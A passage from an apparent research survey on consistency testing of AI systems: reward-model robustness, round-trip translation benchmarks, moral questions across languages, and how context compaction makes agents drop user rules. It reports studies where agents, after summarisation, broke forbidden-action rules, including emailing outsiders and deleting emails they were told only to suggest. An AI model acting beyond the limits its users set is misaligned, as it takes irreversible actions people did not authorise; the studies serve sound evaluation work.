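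| Subject-specific | Shortened code; misleading comments in code; the other response's code appended; swapped answer formats in mathematics; prompts designed to elicit harmful answers |

The suite compares rankings because quotation marks around a response might justify a slightly lower score, but if both responses have them, the better one should still rank higher. Comparing rankings is a sensible way to weaken a consistency requirement when we don't know exactly how the answer should change.

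The transformations differ in how much information they lose. Anyone who knows the cipher can undo it, while deleting a word may remove something important. Shortening code discards variable names but doesn't change what the program does. The evidence that paraphrases keep the original meaning is a small number of manual checks.

Reward models of every type and size lost accuracy when RewardBench's items were transformed. In the benchmark's mathematics items, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from more than 95% to 73%, so its scores had depended partly on the format. The most accurate of the seven models that output a score directly lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench rank might therefore have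 chosen a different one if the items had been worded differently.

Accuracy fell below 50% under some transformations. Lost information alone can't explain a clear drop below 50%, because a model that knew nothing about the responses would be right half the time. The transformation must have pushed the model's preference towards the worse response, for example by adding the comment "bad" to every line of the better program and "good" to every line of the worse one.

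Like other accuracy drops, these figures can understate how many preferences changed. Some transformations changed the scores drastically but hardly affected accuracy. Such changes can matter in training, which depends on the size of the score.

### How a reward model's inconsistency spreads

Training pushes a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If a boxed answer scores higher than the same answer under a heading, the trained model learns to use boxes, and it may learn this more easily than it learns to be correct. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses has a similar effect. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's quality and an independent error due to its wording, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of the winning response's lead in score would come from the error.

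Wu and colleagues propose training reward models to give similar scores to a response y and its paraphrase ỹ. If R is the reward model's score for a response to the prompt x, and s is the score in the training data, training minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where α, set to 10, controls how much consistency counts. The first term keeps the reward model from simply giving every response the same score. The team compared this method with ordinary training:

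| Items | Ordinary: original / transformed | With consistency term: original / transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

The consistency term roughly halved the accuracy drop for both kinds of chat. For difficult chat, more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original items. For safety, the model became less accurate on both versions, and the gap shrank only because its accuracy fell more on the originals. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on transformed items is the better guide to quality, because models may have adapted to quirks of the original benchmark. By that standard, the method helped in three of the four categories.

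Training on paraphrases also helped with other transformations, sometimes more than with paraphrases themselves. For difficult chat, the drop under paraphrase barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop under all other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The drop under paraphrase may have persisted because the benchmark paraphrases both prompts and responses, while the training paraphrased only responses. Some paraphrases may also have changed which response was better, and training shouldn't remove that part of the drop.

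The team then used both reward models to pick the best of 64 responses and to select responses for further training. A judge model preferred the results of the more consistent reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. This supports the claim that inconsistency in the reward model harms the model it trains. But the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases used for training, so part of the preference could reflect a shared style.

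### Round trips as tests of translation

Two benchmarks from 2026 use round trips to test the translator. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) introduces Lost in Translation (LiT). A model translates each of 200 English texts through a chain of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English. Each text goes through eight different chains, for a total of 1,600 tests. A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the final text with the original and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes with a score of at least 80.

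The pass rates depended heavily on how much training text exists in the languages of a chain:

| Model | Plentiful text | Moderate | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8% | 80.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 67.7% | 46.5% | 0.2% |

Small translation errors add up over a chain. If each of the five translations had an independent 90% chance of preserving the text well enough, only 59% of texts would pass all five, which matches Gemini's rate in the last column. One language that the model translates poorly is enough to make a chain fail, and the final English text doesn't show which language was responsible. Gemini passed 78.5% of texts on the African chain but only 40.0% on the South American one, which alternates Portuguese and Spanish with Quechua and Guarani.

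Skorobogat and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. The figure comes from six versions of three open models, and the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. The scores are from round trips through single languages, not from the chains. The correlation is encouraging, but six data points are too few to establish it precisely.

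*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses a simpler round trip, in which a model translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small judge models from different companies score how well the meaning survived, from 1 to 5. Most sentences come with a written statement of the meaning to preserve, and a plain restatement of an idiom gets full marks. On 300 examples, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with the average score of three professional linguists.

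They tested 53 models in 82 configurations, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with a language's share of web text, on a logarithmic scale. The gap between common and rare languages is narrowing with newer models. Four strong models scored between 4.33 and 4.51 on the full set, so the team also reports results for the half where those models did worst.

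In the search for harder sentences, numbers, idioms and conditional statements nearly always survived. Information was lost most consistently when a text mentioned two people of the same gender and only the context showed which of them did what. For example, "She dismissed his concerns" can come back as "the concerns were dismissed". The returned text can still be used to ask whether someone dismissed the concerns, but not to ask who did.

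Burkert and colleagues found that extended reasoning reliably improves translation, while Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that it often does harm, especially in informal text. But in LiT's overall scores, the reasoning version beat the ordinary one by 5 to 17 points in five of seven pairs, and the other two pairs differed by about one point. The evidence for harm is limited to informal text, where the reasoning version did worse in four of the seven pairs. M-GATE wouldn't show such harm clearly, because its judges ignore differences in style and register.

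### Errors that cancel on the way back

Because the same model translates in both directions, a round trip can't show which step caused an error. A good German translation may be translated back badly, and a bad one may still produce the original English. For example, if a model always swaps the German words for "buyer" and "seller" in both directions, the English text comes back correct even though every German contract reverses the two parties. A program that returned the English text untranslated would also get a perfect score.

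Burkert and colleagues acknowledge this problem and keep the intermediate translations, but haven't yet analysed them. Skorobogat and colleagues tested 60 sentences with features that traditionally cause trouble in round trips, such as idioms and ambiguous words, and found that the models ranked much as they did on the main benchmark. The similar ranking doesn't rule out the problem, because errors can cancel in both sets of sentences. A better check would be to have several other models translate each model's German text back into English. If all of them return the wrong meaning, the German text is probably wrong. If only the original model does, the error is in its translation back into English.

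Neither benchmark measures how a model answers a translated question, because both use the model as the transformation T and test its translations. A model can translate a tax question perfectly and still give different advice when asked in German. Abilities can differ widely even in the same language. In M-GATE's other task, models that translated competently were often close to chance at spotting grammatical errors in the same languages, although linguists had picked those sentences to fool models. Translation benchmarks can still help a tester choose a pivot language and estimate how many false alarms to expect.

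### The same moral question in two languages

A proposal on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, does compare answers. Under the name "language equivariance", it suggests asking a model a moral question in English, asking the same question in the model's own German translation, and comparing the two answers. If t is the translation into German, the condition is

f(t(x)) = t(f(x))

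This is a naturality square in which translation changes both the question and the answer. For a yes-or-no question, t only has to turn "yes" into "ja" and "no" into "nein".

Requiring the same answer after translation is reasonable if the translated question means the same as the original, but moral words often have no exact counterpart in another language. Suppose three people want the last place on a course, and the question is whether it is fair to give it to the one who applied first. A German translation could use the borrowed word *fair* or the older *gerecht*, which is closer to "just" and draws attention to who deserves the place. A model could defensibly answer "yes" to the English question and "nein" to the one with *gerecht*. The test would count these answers as inconsistent, even though the translation may have changed the question.

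Translation can also merge two English questions. "Is it fair?" and "Is it just?" may both become "Ist es gerecht?" in German. The test then requires the same answer to both, even though a careful speaker might answer them differently.

The averaging rule suggests a better test. The tester asks the model every English question that the German one could mean and records how often it answers "yes" to each. If it answers "yes" to "fair" 80% of the time and to "just" 40% of the time, its rate for *gerecht* should lie between 40% and 80%. A rate of 60% would therefore not indicate a fault, but a rate of 10% would be hard to explain by the choice of word. Bilingual speakers would have to decide which English questions to include.

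Agreement between the languages is weak evidence. A model that holds the same mistaken moral view in both languages will pass, and its two answers may not be independent. Skorobogat and colleagues examined the reasoning of several models and found that it was almost always in English, whatever the language of the question. A model that translates the German question back into English before reasoning about it is largely answering the same question twice.

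The existing experiments closest to the proposal mostly use tasks where the right answer is easy to define. MT-AIME24 translates competition mathematics problems into many languages, which leaves the correct number unchanged. Skorobogat and colleagues classified the errors of a Qwen3-235B reasoning model on this test in 11 languages. Most errors came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the question, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai. Translation seems to have preserved these problems well, but error counts for each language don't show how often the model's answer to the same problem changed between languages.

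One of the relations that Cho and colleagues collected is for programs that detect harmful messages, a task closer to moral judgement. The tester translates some of a message's words into other languages, and the program must give the same verdict. This requirement is easier to defend than the one for "fair", because a threat usually remains a threat in another language, but it doesn't hold if the translation turns an insult into a harmless word.

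## What happens to an agent's behaviour when its history is summarised?

After their history is summarised, strong AI agents mostly finish their tasks as well as before, but they can stop following the rules that came with the task. An agent calls a language model repeatedly, and each call has to include the history so far: the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of its actions, such as the contents of files it has opened. The model's context window limits how much text it can accept at once. On a long task the history outgrows this window and is replaced with a shorter version, usually a summary, in a process called compaction.

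### Summaries of summaries

According to Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation, when a Claude model's input passes a set size, the software has the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. On every later call, the software drops all messages before the summary, according to AWS's *Compaction* page for the same feature. Test software can also compact histories. In Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, one form of compaction starts by default when the context window is 90% full, as the institute's *Compaction* page explains.

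The next compaction works on the summary plus whatever has happened since. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write this as

S_t = C(S_{t−1}, Δ_t)

Here C is the summariser, S_{t−1} the previous summary and Δ_t the new messages and results. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and other popular agents all work this way. Compaction is therefore a lossy transformation that the software applies repeatedly to the agent's input. Each new summary can lose a detail that the earlier ones kept, whereas covering the same patches of an image again removes nothing more.

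The losses may also compound. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary affects the next. It also notes that benchmarks rarely measure this. *CliffCompaction* (2026) avoids summaries of summaries by keeping material only from the latest stretch of work. Anything older survives only if the agent's later messages and actions happen to carry it forward.

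### Why task scores barely move

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how compaction affects agents on three benchmarks whose tasks take hours. In PaperBench, the agent reimplements a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do well on a given test. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the same open-source agent software, OpenCode.

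The team triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Lowering the threshold from the highest to the lowest raised the average number of compactions per run from 0.7 to 4.9 for Claude and from 2 to 15 for GPT-5.4. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens, and their scores hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini rarely filled enough of its window to trigger compaction, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of compaction.

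These results are stronger evidence against a large effect on the two models than against a small one. The team used three papers and two programs, with two runs per task and setting. The scores cover only runs that produced a valid submission. On PostTrainBench, the results varied too much to support any conclusion.

Salle and colleagues also compared five compaction strategies at the lowest threshold. The default has the model summarise its own work. Three others each add a step to this, either deleting old tool outputs, saving the full history to a file, or removing the model's earlier reasoning before it summarises. The fifth has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary instead. None beat the default. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did using Haiku, but neither clearly hurt Claude. A strategy that works for one model may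 therefore fail for another.

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can reread it after a compaction. The summary alone may not be enough to continue the task, but together with the files it often is. Rules such as "don't use the internet" usually exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover them from its files.

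### What the summaries leave out

The ProgramBench prompt contains three rules: don't copy the original program's code or binary, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had a judge model check whether each summary still included them. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the agents had been explicitly told to include constraints that should persist.

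Repeated compaction probably explains only part of this rise. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude left out 0.51. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they wrote a larger share of the later summaries, which would raise the average number of omitted rules even if no model's summaries got worse.

The team found a similar pattern in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions with human users. They extracted 269 user instructions from 44 sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 19% of the instructions overall. They dropped 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between steps, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A second judge model from another company found more losses overall (24.5%), but again the fewest among instructions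 about what to build.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such instructions side constraints. A side constraint governs how an agent carries out a task and continues to apply until the user changes it or its scope ends. Removing it leaves the main goal intact. They distinguish five types:

| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but let me send them |
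| Information | What it may read, reveal or pass on | Leave my name out of replies |
| Process | How it reaches a result | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

The test used 15 such constraints, usually placed in the first message of long histories of chats, tool use and web research. Each history was compacted once. On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but results varied widely by method. Summaries by GPT-5.4-mini kept about half, ranging from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of history and the summarising prompt. The other methods kept about 6%, but two of them don't write summaries. One of these keeps only the last five turns, so it almost always loses a rule from the first message.

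The chat histories are a questionable test, because the team made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date. But constraints also disappeared from the research histories, which were mostly single sessions. The team also collected 126 constraints that people wrote in real software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

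Process constraints survived least often, which fits the SWE-chat results. Retention reached about 90% on tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, but fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed at a few hundred tokens, so they compressed longer histories much more heavily.

### Does a missing rule change what the agent does?

A missing rule matters only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests whether agents follow a rule before and after their history is summarised. Each session states a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and continues with unrelated work. A later request asks for what the rule forbids. With the full history, none of the seven models broke a rule. After the history was summarised once, they broke it in 30% of sessions, with rates for individual models between 0% and 59%. When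 no rule was given, they did what the rule would have forbidden in 47% of sessions.

A further experiment with one of the models, GLM-5.1, shows that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM never broke the rule when it had a long, uncompressed history. It broke the rule in 60% of sessions when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. Another check covered 81 compacted sessions. It found no violations in the 18 sessions where the rule had survived, but found them in 40% of the 63 where it had not. With only 18 sessions, the true violation rate when the rule survives could still be as high as 15%.

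The model that writes the summary matters more than the model that acts on it. Chen had three models summarise histories for one another and measured how often the acting model broke the rule, in 15 sessions per combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The violation rate ranges from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's, averaged over the acting models. It ranges from 29% when Claude acts to 55% when DeepSeek acts, averaged over the summarisers. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent, but the agent clearly has some influence.

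The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of rule. It raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number, by only 6 points, because the models often refuse requests that break these norms even without being told to. Over four rounds of compaction, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78%.

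These rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary use, because every session ended with a forbidden request and the summaries had a tight word limit. Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in ProgramBench and found at most a weak one. The agent broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped that rule, and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it. The first rate is about twice the second, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction. An agent that has lost the ban on using the internet may never need the internet.

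Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to suggest which of 460 emails to delete, but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, told only to keep going, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction to wait in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Repeating a lost instruction therefore doesn't always restore the original behaviour, perhaps because a summary can also misstate the task. In one session, the summary changed "suggest" to "delete".

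Long histories can weaken a rule even without compaction. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b two possible responses to a request, only one of which obeyed the constraint, and recorded how often it chose that one:

| | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| Constraint in the full history | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Constraint given before compaction | 48–61% | 52–56% | 51–56% |
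| Constraint added after the summary | 96–100% | 95–97% | 94–95% |

The ranges cover six compaction methods. The second row is a fairer baseline for them than the last row, which Wang and colleagues use. Comparing with the last row overstates the harm from compaction, because the model often ignored an old constraint even with the full history. Compared with the second row, the best method for tool use lost about 4 of the 19 points that the constraint had added. For two other models, a constraint in the full history made almost no difference, and both did better with the summary. But when gpt-oss-120b wrote its own responses for six of the constraints, instead of choosing between two responses, compliance fell from 73% with the full history to 32% after compaction, almost as low as the 28% without the constraint.

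An agent that breaks a rule missing from its summary isn't necessarily inconsistent. Suppose one history bans outside emails and another doesn't, but both produce the same summary. Sending an outside email would be wrong in the first case and right in the second, and the acting model can't tell which case it is in. The fault lies with the summariser, or with the software that relied on it to keep the rule. An acting model that knows it is working from a summary should still consider that a rule may have been lost, and ask before doing anything harmful that it can't undo.

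### Keeping the rules outside the summary

The obvious remedy is to store the rules separately and add them to the context after every compaction. The summariser may still lose other parts of the history, but the rules don't pass through it, so their losses can't accumulate. This works because we know in advance that the agent may later need to know which rules apply.

Some software already protects the system message, the part of the context that holds the developer's instructions. Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, but raised violations by 50 percentage points when the same rule came from the user. Chen's own method, constraint pinning, extends this protection to rules from any source by copying them word for word into the context after each compaction. Pinning reduced violations from 30% to zero across all seven models and added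 about 47 tokens. With pinning, the agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history, so it didn't make them overcautious.

Pinning requires software that can recognise a rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a list. The list caught 90–95% of the constraints in the three kinds of history. Adding it after the summary raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%, well above the 59–71% with the full history. The list therefore preserves the constraints and moves them to the end of the context, where the model is more likely to follow them. Asking the summariser to preserve every constraint helped much less. On chat histories, it raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

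These retention scores don't penalise a list for including instructions that the user never meant to last. The list is also designed only to grow, so a constraint would stay on it after the user had withdrawn it. A full version would need a way to remove entries. Chen's method also needs rules that the software can quote, but users often convey what they want through corrections and examples.

Saving the full history to a file loses nothing, but it is a weaker remedy because the agent has to open the file to benefit from it. An agent whose summary omits a rule has no particular reason to look for it. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the file also didn't improve task scores.

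### Consistent in which behaviour?

The same summary can leave one of an agent's behaviours unchanged and alter another. For example, it may contain enough for the agent to decide what to build next but too little for it to decide what is forbidden. A tester who calls an agent consistent therefore has to say in which behaviour, and test each one separately. Let b(H) be how often the agent does something, such as finishing the task or asking before it deletes a file, when it continues from the full history H, and let b(C(H)) be how often it does so when it continues from the summary. The agent is consistent in that behaviour if the two rates are equal.

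Salle and colleagues scored their ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs in two ways. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however many compactions a run had. When they gave zero to every run that broke a rule, the score fell from 0.03 below that average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. This fall can't be detected from the ordinary score. The result doesn't show that compaction caused the fall, because longer runs have more compactions but also more time to break a rule.

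Compaction can also change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,514 data-analysis tasks. Their software rewrote the agent's memory after every step, far more often than most agents compact. Average accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, but the agents repeated more actions and cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much to run. GPT-5.5 normally answered one question about stock exchanges within seven calls to the model. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to check it. On one of the five benchmarks, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs with compaction reached 100 calls, which never happened without it.

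Task success isn't always stable either. Min and colleagues tested the model MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and can look up earlier information again. They limited the context to 16,000 tokens or fewer, far less than Salle and colleagues allowed. As the limit tightened, success fell, especially on long tasks, and the agent more often solved a task in one run and failed it in another. Deleting the oldest messages worked as well as summarising at every limit except the smallest. Since the agent could look up missing facts, Min and colleagues suspect that summaries also make it harder for the model to tell what it has already done.

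A tester could instead try to cover all behaviours at once by comparing the agent's next actions. *RECAP*, a training method for agents that is unrelated to the image tests of the same name, penalises the divergence

D_KL(π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | history))

where π gives the model's probabilities for what it writes next. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Together with a reward for finishing the task, this penalty raised a small model's scores by 4.6 points on a research benchmark and 4.3 on a programming one, compared with training on the reward alone. The penalty treats the agent's behaviour with the full history as the standard, even where that behaviour is wrong.

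Min and colleagues used the total variation distance to measure how much the agent's probabilities for its next app command differed from those it had with the full history. The distance was 0.149 when the agent had an old summary plus the recent messages in full, 0.233 when those messages had been merged into a new summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, summarising preserved only about 40% of the recent messages' effect.

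An agent's behaviour can change seriously even when the overall distance is small. Suppose compaction raises the chance that an agent deletes a file without permission from zero to 3% at each step. That adds only 0.03 to the distance, but over ten steps the agent has a 26% chance of deleting at least one file without permission. Tests should therefore count rare and harmful actions separately.

A tester can attribute a change to one particular compaction only by running the agent from the same point with and without it. Min and colleagues did this at 590 compactions, letting the agent take up to five actions each time. The agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail or be blocked with compaction than without it. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) used such paired runs to test whether software could predict harmful compactions and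 postpone them. Simple rules based on the agent's recent actions ranked a harmful compaction above a harmless one in only 55–62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Even repeating the paired runs at the same compactions gave the correct ranking in only 72% of pairs, so a tester needs many runs from each point before attributing harm to a particular summary.
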